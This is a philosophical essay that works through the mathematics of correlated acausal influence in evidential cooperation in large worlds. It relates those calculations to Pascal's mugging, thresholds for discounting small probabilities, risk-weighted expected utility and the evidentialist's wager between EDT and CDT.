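Under full correlation, either all of the agents are linked to you or none are. Suppose there are a million agents and the chance that all are linked is 1 in 1,000. Each agent then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being linked, so the expected number of linked agents is 1,000, as it was with independent links. But K, the actual number, is a million with a probability of 0.1% and zero with a probability of 99.9%, so it is never close to 1,000. In the box version, all the balls have the same colour, so you can learn it from a single draw.

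In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Chi and Aldred claim that believing in small acausal influence leads to a Pascal's mugging only if you think your influences are fully correlated. They consider that view unlikely unless it follows from great confidence in CDT, and they think such confidence is unjustified. Both claims are too strong. You can have a high chance of influencing nobody even when the links are far from fully correlated, and people who fully accept EDT may have other reasons to think that many links depend on a single fact.

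Full correlation between links is easy to confuse with perfect correlation between decisions. In his example calculation, Oesterheld assumes a group of agents who either all cooperate or all defect. If you know you belong to the group, you know that every other member is linked to you, so there is no uncertainty about K.

### How much dependence is too much

Score each agent 1 if it is linked to you and 0 if it isn't, so that K is the sum of the scores. Each score has a variance of p(1 − p). If r is the correlation between one agent's link and another's, any two scores have a covariance of r × p(1 − p). With n agents there are n(n − 1) such covariances to add, counting each pair in both orders, which gives (own calculation)

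variance of K = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

When r is 0, this is the variance for independent draws. But r is multiplied by almost the total number of agents, so even a tiny r can greatly increase the variance. With a million agents and an r of 0.001, the variance is about a thousand times what it would be if the links were independent.

To see how predictable K is, compare its standard deviation with its expected value, np. As n grows, the ratio of the two approaches

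√(r(1 − p)/p)

If the links are independent, the ratio of K's standard deviation to its expected value shrinks towards zero as the population grows, but with any positive r it levels off. If p is small, it levels off at about √(r/p), so K is predictable only if r is small compared with p, not just compared with 1. In a large population with p = 0.001, an r of 0.00001 gives a standard deviation of about 10% of the expected number. If r is 0.01, which most people would call a very weak correlation, the standard deviation is more than three times the expected number.

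Few people have intuitions about the correlation between two links, but the condition can also be stated in terms of how much one link raises the probability of another. If you learned that one randomly chosen agent is linked to you, your probability that another agent is linked would rise from p to p′ = p + r(1 − p). In a large population, the chance that at least one agent is linked to you is at least p/p′ (own calculation). This follows from a standard inequality, by which the chance that K is above zero is at least E(K)²/E(K²), where E is the expected value. E(K) is np, and for large n, E(K²) is about n²pp′.

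So if learning of one link would raise the probability you assign to a link with the next agent by only 1%, you can be about 99% sure that at least one agent is linked to you. If it would double that probability, there may be a 50% chance that no agent is linked to you, or a 90% chance if it would multiply the probability by ten.

The table shows four cases, each with a million agents and a p of 0.001, so the expected number linked is always 1,000. In the two middle rows, every agent has the same chance of being linked, called the link rate. If you knew this rate, the links would be independent. Because you don't know it, the rate is a common factor, a single unknown fact on which all the links depend.

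| How the links depend on one another | r (own calculation) | Standard deviation of K (own calculation) | Chance that none is linked (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent links | 0 | 32 | less than 10^(−434) |
| Even chance that the link rate is 0.002 or 0 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 50% |
| One-in-ten chance that the link rate is 0.01, otherwise 0 | 0.009 | 3,000 | 90% |
| Full correlation | 1 | 32,000 | 99.9% |

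Nearly all of the change happens while r is below 1%. With an even smaller p, a correlation of 0.001 is enough to produce an extreme long shot. Suppose the link rate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being 0.001 and is otherwise zero. Then p is one in a million and r is 0.001, but the chance that nobody is linked to you is 99.9%, the same as under full correlation in the table (own calculation).

So Chi and Aldred's condition, taken literally, is too narrow. They also describe the belief they mean as a low probability of influencing all agents and a high probability of influencing none. Changing "all" to "many" would make that description cover these cases too.

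A high r doesn't mean that K is probably zero, though. Suppose the link rate is 0.0005 with a probability of 36/37 and 0.019 with a probability of 1/37. The expected number linked is 1,000 and r is 0.009, as in the third row of the table, but you can be almost certain that at least about 500 agents are linked to you (own calculation). K varies just as widely as in that row, but the uncertainty is about how far above 500 it is. Whether K might be zero depends on how low the link rate could be.

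### Links that come in blocks

A common factor may affect some agents and not others. Chi and Aldred suggest that there may be several clusters of decision-making processes, and that agents might influence only others in their own cluster. In a simple model, a million agents are divided into equal blocks. Each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance, independent of the other blocks, that all its agents are linked to you, and otherwise none of them are.

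The chance that you have no links at all is then 0.999 to the power of the number of blocks, which is about 90% with 100 blocks, 37% with 1,000 and 0.0045% with 10,000 (own calculation). The correlation r is roughly 1 divided by the number of blocks, so K becomes predictable only when there are far more than 1/p blocks. Even with 10,000 blocks, the standard deviation of K is about a third of its expected value.

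The number of blocks therefore matters more than the number of agents for being nearly certain that you have at least one link. If the same 100 blocks held ten times as many agents, each linked block would give you ten times as many links, but there would still be a 90% chance that no block was linked to you. A galaxy full of agents who all inherited one way of thinking from the same ancestors might count as a single block.

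This model leaves out your own place in the population. If reasoners fall into clusters, you are presumably in one, and you may only need to know its size.

### A definite ten million

Suppose a billion agents, including you, are divided into 100 equal groups. All the members of a group make the same decision. Each group is equally likely to cooperate or defect, regardless of what the other groups do. You don't know who else is in your group, so any given agent has a 1% chance of being linked to you, and c is 0.01. As in Oesterheld's example with a billion agents, you should expect 10 million more cooperators if you cooperate than if you defect. Here you can also be certain that about 10 million agents are linked to you, because that is the size of your group.

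The total number of cooperators is much less certain. Its standard deviation is 50 million, compared with about 16,000 if every agent decided independently (own calculation). Oesterheld's premise that the agents' decisions are mostly independent therefore fails for the population as a whole, even though any two decisions have a correlation of only 0.01. Chi and Aldred's premise that your influences are somewhat independent doesn't explain why K is certain either, because you are linked to all the members of a group or to none of them. K is certain because you know that exactly one group is linked to you and how large it is.

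If you change the sizes of the groups, the certainty disappears. Suppose 100 million of the billion agents decide as a single group, while the other 900 million each decide independently. If you are equally likely to be any of the billion, you have a 10% chance of being in the group. Another agent is linked to you only if you are both in it, which has a 10% × 10%, or 1%, chance. So c is still 0.01 and the expected number linked is still 10 million, but there is a 90% chance that nobody is linked to you and a 10% chance that 100 million are (own calculation). The correlation between links is now about 0.09, nine times p.

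The common factor here is whether your way of reasoning is widespread or idiosyncratic, which is a fact about you. Two people could agree completely about what the population is like and still disagree about whether they influence anyone, because one has better reason to think her way of reasoning is typical.

### An unknown rate of cooperation

You can also get the same numbers without any groups. Suppose every agent, including you, cooperates independently with the same probability, but you don't know it. Your beliefs about this probability follow a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 49.5. This is a bell-shaped curve centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

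The mean of a beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of the two. Each cooperator you observe adds 1 to the first parameter, and each defector adds 1 to the second. Treat your own choice as one such observation:

- If you cooperate, your estimate for every other agent is 50.5/100, or 50.5%.
- If you defect, it is 49.5/100, or 49.5%.

So c is 0.01, and with a billion agents you should again expect 10 million more cooperators if you cooperate. The standard deviation of the total is again about 50 million (own calculation). Except that whole groups decide together, the two models give almost the same forecast.

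However, no definite set of agents is linked to you in this model. If you knew the common rate, your choice would be no evidence about anyone else's. You learn about the rate from your choice much as a pollster learns about an electorate from one voter. The natural reading is that the rate and every other agent's decision would have been the same whatever you had chosen. On that reading K is zero, but EDT still favours cooperating as strongly as it does with 100 groups.

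Some of Oesterheld's reasoning fits this model better than it fits the box of balls. He argues that negative correlations are rare because learning that one agent cooperates raises your estimate of how many agents do. This is updating on an unknown rate. It gives you a positive c, but it doesn't show that any particular agents would have acted differently if you had.

The difference can matter even to people who care only about expected value, if they don't follow EDT. Oesterheld distinguishes correlations that come from a common cause, such as a gene in the medical cases, from correlations between agents who use similar decision algorithms. He notes that under several theories, including Wolfgang Spohn's variant of CDT and Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, you should cooperate with similar reasoners but ignore the gene. If your choice only tells you about a rate that earlier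 conditions already settled, you may well have to ignore that too under these theories. Even under EDT, the influence may be smaller than it looks, because if you can tell before you decide how strongly you are inclined to cooperate, you have already learned most of what your choice would tell you about the rate.

### Whether reasoning converges

Doubt about EDT is an obvious common factor, because if CDT is correct, none of the links give you any reason to cooperate. But someone without that doubt still has to consider whether different minds reason in the same way.

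Hofstadter thought that rational agents would reach the same decision. In his article about a twenty-player game, which Oesterheld quotes, he compared the decision to dividing 507 by 13. Schoolchildren work out the answer rather than choose it, and all who do so correctly get 39. Likewise, he argued, if reasoning leads you to cooperate, it will lead every other rational player to cooperate. He called this "a statement of faith that reasoning is universal".

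If the problem has a uniquely rational answer, all competent reasoners who consider it are linked to one another, however differently they are built. Otherwise, none of them are linked in this way. Oesterheld relies more on similarity between decision algorithms than on common rationality, partly because no authority can tell distant agents that they are all rational. He says that even if he received Hofstadter's letter, he wouldn't think his decision determined the other players' with near certainty.

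Suppose you give convergence a 10% chance. You think that if it holds, 1% of agents will consider the problem carefully enough to be linked to you, and that if it doesn't, none will. These numbers, from the third row of the table, give a 90% chance that you influence nobody.

This example's weak point is its assumption that nobody is linked to you if reasoning doesn't converge. Some agents would presumably reason as you do by coincidence. If one in a million do and there are a trillion agents, about a million are linked to you without convergence and about 10 billion with it. The expected value of K is then about a billion, so there is a 90% chance that K is only about a thousandth of that (own calculation). But you can be almost certain that K is at least close to a million.

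This is a good reply on Chi and Aldred's behalf. For K to be zero, the link rate must be below about 1 in n, which is an extreme claim in a large enough universe. Ordinary doubts about whether alien minds resemble ours would make a low rate plausible, but not one so low that nobody anywhere reasons as you do.

A large population also helps against some of the accidents that can break a link. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Buhler says he might approach the same decision in two ways, depending on the day. On an ambitious day, he would try to identify the conditions for being entangled with another agent, look for evidence that they hold, and calculate whether to cooperate. On another day, he would decide that the odds were too poor to be worth investigating and defect. He expects that the vast majority of agents who accept superrationality would not arrive at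 the first approach.

Accidents like these could make p extremely small. But the moods of distant agents don't depend on one another, so if moods were the only obstacle, the links would be close to independent. With a p of one in a trillion and 10^20 agents, about 100 million agents would be linked to you, with a standard deviation of only 10,000 (own calculation). Only a doubt that applies to all the agents together could make it likely that you have no links in a population this size.

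### Whether distant agents face the same choice

Two agents can reason alike and still not be linked if they see themselves as facing different decisions. Oesterheld thinks people are good at recognising which features of a decision carry over to someone else. In his example, Anna injures her right arm and bandages it. If you later see Bob injure his left arm, you expect him to bandage his left arm, because Anna's behaviour is evidence about how people treat wounds, not about which arm they bandage.

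For the same reason, a player called Dennis can't make it rational for everyone in Hofstadter's game except people called Dennis to cooperate. He would exempt himself because he wants more money, and a player called Dana who reasons the same way will exempt people called Dana.

If the actions open to two civilizations had almost nothing in common, it is much less clear what description they would share. Oesterheld compares the problem to Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that you should act only on a maxim you could will everyone to follow. To apply it, you must first identify the maxim behind an act, and nobody seems to know precisely how. Oesterheld thinks a correct theory would settle how decisions correlate, but agents who don't have the theory yet must guess.

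Chi and Aldred know of unpublished arguments that agents' options differ so much that ECL is irrelevant. They are more optimistic, because they think that very different agents could all consider the same abstract act of committing to benefit the combined values of everyone they cooperate with. If you made this commitment, that would be evidence that others make it too, whatever their concrete options. This requires that many kinds of agents would naturally think of the commitment, that they can bind themselves to it, and that they are in reasonably similar situations when they decide whether to make it.

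A reader who replied to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* calls this assumption "a huge crux" and is not convinced by it. The reader credits Em Cooper with pointing out the issue. You can intend to do something without making your future self do it. Suppose you make the commitment today, and in ten years you have a chance to help other values in a way that sets back your own. The reader thinks your decision then is more likely to be linked to the decisions of agents in a similar concrete situation than to anyone's decision about the abstract commitment. If so, helping in ten years would not be evidence that agents with quite different options are helping too. The reader finds the question philosophically confusing and isn't confident of this answer.

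Whether abstract commitments can do what Chi and Aldred hope has much the same answer for every agent, or at least for every agent that is no better than humans at binding itself. This makes it a common factor in the links between agents with different options. If the answer is no, you would still be linked to agents who reason as you do and whose concrete options resemble yours, and a large universe may contain many of them.

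Other obstacles would rule out influence over only one class of agents. Chi and Aldred mention distant superintelligences that might already know everything about us. If they did, our actions would already be settled from their point of view, so we could not influence them.

### Whether anyone but close copies is linked

A large universe probably contains some agents linked to you, but they may all be close copies. Close copies mostly share your values, so you don't need to trade favours with them, although Oesterheld notes that coordinating with them can be useful. ECL depends on how many linked agents have values different from yours. If only close copies can be linked to you, that number is zero however large the universe is. Agents who reason as you do by coincidence don't increase it, because they are all close copies too.

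Oesterheld is sceptical of this objection. He points out that decision theories, as people currently conceive of them, are compatible with very many kinds of minds. An agent who follows EDT can have any values and can use all kinds of mechanisms to assign conditional probabilities.

This shows that agents with different values can follow the same theory, but agents need more than a shared theory to be linked. The variety of mechanisms counts against Oesterheld's reply. Alice, who kept her dollar, and Bob, who was willing to pay, could both follow EDT and still choose differently, because they disagreed about c. Minds that assign conditional probabilities in very different ways will often disagree like this. However, Oesterheld offers his reply only as a reason for scepticism, and says that definitive conclusions are difficult while the underlying theory is unsettled.

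Buhler develops the objection with an analogy from biology. If two animals look and behave exactly alike, they usually have a common ancestor, and only rarely did they evolve the same features separately. He thinks links between agents also mostly come from a shared origin, such as similar genes, experiences or mental architecture. These also shape what an agent values, so agents linked to you will tend to share your values. DiGiovanni, who takes a similar view of shared values, writes in a later comment that his case against ECL "basically holds up".

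Buhler supports his premise about shared origins by comparing Alice before lunch with a distant stranger. But this compares only two agents, and strangers may far outnumber near-copies. Suppose there are 1,000 near-copies of Alice, each with a 50% chance of being linked to her, and a trillion strangers, each with a one-in-a-million chance. She should expect 500 linked near-copies and a million linked strangers (own calculation). To show that most linked agents share Alice's origin, Buhler would need to show that a stranger's chance of being linked is low enough to outweigh the number of strangers.

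The analogy also works better for some kinds of large universe than for others. Under the many-worlds interpretation, agents in different branches may share a real past, just as related species do. Two civilizations that arose separately in distant parts of space have no common ancestors, so any resemblance between them must have developed independently. Buhler could reply that similar origins are enough, because agents who developed in similar ways will tend to have similar values. This is reasonable, but it would only make links to agents with other values rarer, not rule them out.

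Your decision may also be linked to a stranger's more easily than the comparison with a copy suggests. The stranger needs to share only the part of your reasoning that produces this decision, not your memories or tastes. Agents with very different values could follow Oesterheld's heuristic of helping other agents when they gain much more than the helper loses. But it is uncertain how many of them would adopt it for the same reasons as you and under the same conditions.

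Someone who is certain of EDT could therefore still think it 90% likely that only close copies are linked to her. If she thinks that 1% of agents with other values are linked to her if that view is wrong, p for these agents is 0.001, as in the table, and r is about 0.009. If she learned that one of them was linked to her, she would have to give up the view that only close copies are linked, and her estimate for the next would rise tenfold, to 1%. Her belief is close to the one Chi and Aldred describe, that she probably influences none of the agents who matter for ECL, but she holds it without any confidence in CDT. A 10% chance of influencing many agents is not tiny, though. This would be a Pascal's mugging only if she were almost certain that only close copies are linked to her, and the arguments for that view are too informal to justify such confidence. Buhler himself warns that he probably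 asserts his views more strongly than he holds them.

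## Pascal's mugging, small probabilities and aversion to risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem of tiny chances of enormous payoffs in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging* quotes the post's example, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if refused. In this notation for huge numbers, 3^^3 is more than 7 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing 3^^3 threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. You would surely think the stranger was lying. But under the usual formal versions of Occam's razor, the prior probability of a hypothesis depends on how briefly it can be stated, and adding a few symbols can increase the number of victims much faster than it reduces this probability.

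Bostrom (2009) tells the story with smaller numbers in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to him, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives an expected value of 100 happy days. Pascal maximises expected utility and his utility has no upper limit, so he hands over the wallet. Baumann (2009) points out that the mugger names the payoff only after hearing the probability, so he can always make the payoff large enough.

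Guesses about the size of the universe can have a similar effect, although nobody sets the number of distant agents in this way. Suppose you are almost sure that there are a billion other agents, but think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that there are 10^30. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being linked to you, the improbable hypothesis adds 10^18 to the expected number of links, while the probable one adds only a million (own calculation). The improbable hypothesis therefore dominates the calculation, as the mugger's promise does. However, if the links are independent, you can ignore that hypothesis and still be almost certain of about a million links, whereas Pascal has no reason to pay once he ignores the possibility of magic.

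This is why Oesterheld thinks, as do Chi and Aldred, that many nearly independent chances are unlike a mugging. Suppose Pascal gives up his wallet in exchange for a million promises of payment. If they come from a million unconnected strangers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his word, about 1,000 of them will pay. If they all come from one mugger, whose magic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, Pascal will probably get nothing.

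Chi and Aldred also argue that neither of ECL's main assumptions, that the world is large and that choices matter for noncausal reasons, is very unlikely. This helps, but an argument with plausible assumptions can still be a Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic estimates of how everyday actions could affect it, yet the chance that the pint makes any difference is infinitesimal. Whether ECL has the same problem depends on how likely you are to have any links at all, and that depends on whether the links exist independently of one another.

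For a given expected number of links, the answer matters only to people who ignore very small probabilities or who dislike risk.

### What to apply a cut-off to

Pascal could keep his wallet by treating every sufficiently small probability as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended such a policy in a 2019 paper, and Petra Kosonen has studied how best to formulate it.

Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that people who always prefer a modest guaranteed benefit to a tiny chance of a vast one have to decline some attractive trade-offs. They must also either rank similar gambles inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. For example, someone who ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 would value a 1 in 9,999 chance of saving a billion lives at about 100,000 lives, and a 1 in 10,001 chance at nothing (own calculation). Wilkinson adds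 that people who always prefer the guaranteed benefit would have to let their rankings depend on remote events that their choice doesn't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. He finds it much more plausible to accept the tiny chance of a vast benefit.

Anyone who accepts these drawbacks still has to decide which probabilities the cut-off applies to. Suppose you ignore probabilities below 1 in 10,000, and each of a billion other agents has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being linked to you. The expected number of linked agents is then 10,000. You could apply the cut-off to each agent's link separately, or to the whole prospect, which gives a probability for each possible total number of links.

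| How the links depend on one another | Links left if you discount agent by agent (own calculation) | Links left if you discount the whole prospect (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent links | none | about 10,000, almost certainly |
| Full correlation | none | none |

Discounting small probabilities agent by agent is hard to defend. Suppose a factory releases a chemical that gives each of a billion people an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal disease. About 10,000 people will die, and it would be absurd for the factory's owner to ignore these deaths because each person's risk is below the cut-off. The result also depends on how you group the agents. If you consider them twenty at a time, each group has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing a link, which is above the cut-off (own calculation).

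Discounting the whole prospect avoids these problems, but only if you define outcomes carefully. With ten trillion agents instead of a billion, the expected number linked is 100 million and the standard deviation is 10,000. Even the most likely exact number has a probability of only about 1 in 25,000 (own calculation). Someone who applied the cut-off to each exact number would ignore them all, although she could be almost certain of having at least 99.9 million links. It makes more sense to apply the cut-off to the probability of having at least a given number of links, and so ignore only the numbers you are very unlikely to reach.

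This version of the policy still counts some cases in which you probably influence nobody. Someone who thinks it 90% likely that only close copies are linked to her still sees a 10% chance of links to agents with other values, which is a thousand times the cut-off of 1 in 10,000. She would ignore the links only if the single fact they all depend on were less likely than that cut-off.

### Disliking risk

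A risk-averse person might take every probability into account and still prefer a smaller guaranteed benefit to a gamble that is better on average. In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson (2022) compares a guaranteed rescue of one drowning person with spinning a roulette wheel that has a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38 people and otherwise saves nobody. The wheel saves slightly more than one person on average, but he grants that the guaranteed rescue can seem better.

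There are two standard ways to allow for this preference. In expected utility theory, each additional life can add less utility than the one before. If saving v lives has a utility of √v, the certain rescue is worth 1 and the wheel only √38/37, or about 0.17 (own calculation). The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory instead changes the weight of the probabilities. With the possible utilities in order from the lowest, u₁, to the highest, the value of an option is

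u₁ + the sum, over each later step, of (uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁) × r(probability of getting at least uⱼ)

You start with the value of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement in value, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) is p, the result is ordinary expected utility. For a risk-averse person, r(p) is less than p. If r(p) is p² and every life counts equally, the wheel is worth 38 × (1/37)², or about 0.03 lives (own calculation).

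Whether the links are independent can matter a great deal to a person like this. In the game with a million other players, defecting is worth $5 to you and each cooperator is worth $2. Suppose each player has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being linked to you, and all the unlinked players will defect. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of $2,000, whether or not the links are independent. With r(p) = p² and independent links, its risk-weighted value is about $1,964. But if the links are fully correlated, you have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting $2,000,000, which has a risk-weighted value of only $2 (own calculation). A risk-averse follower of EDT would therefore cooperate if the links were independent but defect if they were fully correlated.

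### Why many similar choosers reduce risk

Wilkinson asks whether a follower of EDT can be risk-averse in moral decisions at all. His argument against it can be stated in five steps:

1. Many other agents face choices with similar stakes and probabilities, and your choice is evidence about theirs.
2. A benefit to a distant stranger matters as much as a benefit to someone nearby, and the total value is the sum of all the benefits.
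3. Under EDT, choosing the wheel is therefore like choosing many spins, one for each agent who chooses as you do.
4. If the spins are independent, the average number of people saved per spin gets closer to its expected value as the number of spins grows.
5. With enough spins, the wheel will almost certainly save more people than the certain rescues would, so even risk-averse people should prefer it.

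A million spins would save about 1,027,000 people, with a standard deviation of about 6,200. The chance that they save more people than a million certain rescues would is above 99.999% (own calculation). A follower of CDT would consider only their own spin, so the argument gives them no reason to be less risk-averse. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* discusses a related argument based on the many decisions one person makes over a lifetime. The EDT version replaces those with the decisions of agents elsewhere.

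One might object, as in the standard reply about the smoker, that your desire to spin the wheel is already evidence of what similar agents want, so your choice adds no further evidence. Wilkinson answers that similar agents also resemble you in how they respond to their desires, and that you don't know how you will respond until you choose.

The number of spins needed depends on how risk-averse you are. With a utility of √v, a thousand are enough. When r(p) is p², it takes about 17,000 spins before the wheel is better (own calculation). Wilkinson says that a thousand are enough in this case too, but the wheel's risk-weighted value would then be only about 920 lives.

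For some people, no finite number of spins makes the wheel the better choice. Suppose the utility of saving v lives is 1 − 2^(−v), so that you want the expected value of 2^(−v) to be as low as possible. For independent spins, this expected value is the product of the values for the single spins. With n spins, it is about 0.97^n for the wheel and 0.5^n for the certain rescues (own calculation), so the certain rescues are better for every n. Wilkinson recognises this exception, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion. He makes another for people who give extra weight to complete certainty, since a finite number of spins can never guarantee the better result.

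With finitely many agents, EDT makes many risk-averse people behave more like people who maximise expected value, but it doesn't eliminate risk aversion. Wilkinson's stronger conclusion, that risk aversion disappears in practice, requires some chance that there are infinitely many correlated agents.

His argument also leaves out the possibility that links depend on one another. He allows for agents who are only partly correlated with you, but he treats each one's choice as a separate trial. If all the links might be missing for the same reason, adding agents doesn't reduce the risk that you influence nobody. That risk is why cooperating is worth only $2 under full correlation.

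### Outcomes that depend on the same facts

Even if you were certain that a million agents would choose as you do, the results of their choices might not be independent. Wilkinson's example is a choice between saving one life for certain and using a method with a 50% chance of saving three. If the method works for you, that may be evidence that it works for others too.

Suppose a million linked agents, including you, face this choice. If the method succeeds or fails independently for each agent, it saves about 1.5 million people in total, with a standard deviation of only 1,500. If a general fact determines whether the method works for all of them or for none, there is a 50% chance that it saves three million people and a 50% chance that it saves nobody. With r(p) = p², that prospect is worth 750,000 lives, less than the million they could save for certain (own calculation). A risk-averse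 person would therefore choose the certain option, just as she would if acting alone.

Wilkinson replies that averages can still converge when outcomes are dependent. He relies on a version of the law of large numbers that Sergei Bernstein proved in 1927, which requires that the outcomes have bounded variance and that the correlation between them fades towards zero. Wilkinson thinks it highly plausible that the correlation does fade with distance, so that the result of your own choice is weaker evidence about results further away.

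This is reasonable for local luck, such as the weather during a rescue, but some facts are the same everywhere. The reader of Chi and Aldred's Q&A who would estimate the total separately for each value of a common factor agrees with Wilkinson that large numbers can limit risk aversion. But the same reader mentions several factors that correlated agents may share. These agents may face similar difficulty in making AI systems pursue the intended goals. They may also be trying to help similar beings, so if one agent is wrong about whether these beings are conscious or how much they matter, the others will probably be wrong too.

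Suppose the method that saves three people has the same success rate for everyone, equally likely to be 70% or 30%. A single agent's chance of success is 50%, so someone with r(p) = p² would choose to save one life for certain. With a million linked agents, the method saves about 2.1 million people if the rate is 70% and about 900,000 if it is 30%. She weights the difference of 1.2 million by 0.25 and adds the result to 900,000, which gives a value of 1.2 million. This exceeds the 1 million saved by the certain option, so she now prefers the method (own calculation). The large number of agents removes the luck of individual attempts but not the uncertainty about the rate. Whether that uncertainty makes her choose the certain option depends on how low the worse rate is.

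The same reader suggests that acausal influence can turn an action with a small local chance of success, such as buying a lottery ticket, into one that probably makes a large difference overall. If a billion linked agents each take an independent one-in-a-million chance of saving a million lives, about a thousand of them will succeed (own calculation). This doesn't strengthen the case for paying Bostrom's mugger. If a billion linked Pascals each met such a mugger, their prospects would all depend on whether the mugger's kind of magic exists, and handing over a billion wallets would not make that any more likely.

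### A wager on evidential decision theory

People who think CDT is probably right might still have a reason to follow EDT. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues) presents a moral version of Newcomb's problem. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a highly reliable predictor foresaw that you would take only box B, and nothing if she foresaw that you would take both. Under CDT you should take both boxes, because that saves one more person whatever is in box B. Under EDT you should take only box B, because you would expect to save ten people instead of one.

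MacAskill and his co-authors, one of whom is Oesterheld, argue that an altruistic person should usually follow EDT in such conflicts even if she thinks CDT much more likely to be correct. Their argument has three premises:

- She should give EDT some credence, because well-informed experts disagree about it.
- Many other people probably face similar problems. If she takes only box B, this is evidence that they do so too and save more lives. That raises the stakes under EDT but leaves them unchanged under CDT.
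- When she is unsure which theory is right, she should hedge. If much more is at stake under one theory and it isn't too unlikely, she should do what that theory recommends.

Suppose she has 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT. Under EDT, each perfectly correlated agent who takes only box B saves about nine more people than by taking both. Under CDT, taking only box B costs one life. If N is the number of perfectly correlated agents, including her, hedging favours box B alone when

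0.01 × 9 × N > 0.99 × 1

The two sides are equal at 11 agents, so a twelfth tips the balance (own calculation). With a 99% reliable predictor, the difference is 8.8 lives, and MacAskill and colleagues put the break-even point at 11.25. If her choice shifts each other agent's chance of taking only box B by one percentage point, she needs 1,025 of them. MacAskill and colleagues consider these figures conservative, because by one estimate Earth alone could sustain 10^16 human lives in the future.

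### Whether to hedge

The case for hedging depends largely on examples. Suppose that a clear box holds $980,000, and an opaque box holds $1 million only if a 99% reliable predictor predicted that you would take only the opaque box. Under EDT, both choices have the same expected value of $990,000, while under CDT taking both boxes is worth $980,000 more. Even if you have 90% credence in EDT, taking both is no worse under either theory, and it seems clear that you should. But if only the correct theory matters and EDT is correct, you have no reason to prefer either choice.

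MacAskill and colleagues also appeal to intuitions about stakes. If the opaque box might hold a million doses of the cure and the clear box only a stick of gum, most people would probably leave the gum. If the contents were swapped, taking both boxes would seem better. In an experiment that they and others ran, people were more likely to take one box when the stakes under EDT were higher.

Their third example is a book from the year 10,000 that reveals the correct decision theory and costs $5. You know you will forget its contents after making your choice. If you should simply follow the correct theory, buying the book is a waste of money, because you would do better to make the right choice without paying. But with nine lives at stake under EDT and one under CDT, it would seem reckless not to buy it.

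The example of the book and the one with nearly equal amounts support only the weaker claim that you should take your uncertainty into account somehow. Hedging also leads to a regress, because you need a further theory of how to weigh EDT against CDT, and you should presumably be uncertain about that theory too. One alternative is to follow whichever theory you find most likely, however little is at stake under it. MacAskill and colleagues admit that they can't give this view zero credence. They call it an open question whether you should hedge, and argue mainly that if you should hedge, you should usually follow EDT.

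### Comparing what is at stake

To hedge between EDT and CDT, you have to compare what is at stake under each. This is a familiar difficulty for people uncertain between moral theories, since it is unclear how to weigh five deaths under one theory against a broken rule under another. MacAskill and colleagues think the comparison is easier here, because EDT and CDT disagree about which probabilities to use, not about how good the outcomes are. They therefore measure the stakes under both theories in lives saved.

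They discuss the objection that measuring both decision theories in lives saved unfairly favours EDT. The total and average views of welfare illustrate the worry. If you assume that an additional unit of welfare is equally valuable under both views in a world with one person, then giving one unit to each of a million people is a million times more valuable on the total view than on the average view. The total view would then decide almost every case where the two conflict, because of how you chose to compare them. Similarly, measuring in lives saved lets EDT decide almost every conflict between the decision theories once there are enough correlated agents.

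MacAskill and colleagues reply that their scale can also favour CDT. Suppose you can give an effective charity either the contents of an opaque box or those contents plus $10,000. The box holds $20,000 if a 99% reliable predictor foresaw that you would take only the box, and is otherwise empty. Your evil twin faces the same choice with half the money, chooses exactly as you do, and gives everything to a cause that undoes the charity's work. Under CDT, taking the extra $10,000 as well is better by $10,000. Under EDT, taking only the box is better by just $4,800, though the difference would be $9,600 without the twin.

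This shows that the scale doesn't guarantee higher stakes under EDT. But MacAskill and colleagues also think such cases are rare, because if your choice is correlated with one person's choice, it is probably correlated with a great many other people's. So in practice, the evil twin case won't do much to reassure someone who finds it suspicious that a theory she considers unlikely should decide almost every conflict. Comparing stakes between EDT and CDT is still more natural than comparing them between the total and average views, since followers of EDT and CDT can agree completely about how valuable each life is.

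### One doubt about every agent

Adding agents raises the stakes if EDT is right, but doesn't make it any more likely to be right. Someone with 1% credence in EDT who is certain that a billion agents are linked to her would still think it 99% likely that none of these links gives her a reason to take only box B. Her doubt about EDT applies to all the links at once, so her gamble is all-or-nothing, as it would be under full correlation, even if the links themselves are independent. Pascal would face the same kind of gamble if he bought a million promises from one mugger.

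The comparison with Pascal's mugging isn't perfect, because she isn't unsure about what will happen. Pascal would eventually find out whether he had been cheated, but two people could agree on how many agents will take only box B, given each choice she might make, and still disagree about whether this is relevant to what she should do.

If she treats the theories as two possible states of the world and is risk-averse about them, the wager can still succeed. With r(p) = p², EDT has a weight of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, so she needs about 1,100 perfectly correlated agents instead of about 11 (own calculation). In a large universe, that makes little difference. Ignoring probabilities below 1 in 10,000 would not rule out the wager either, since her credence in EDT is a hundred times higher.

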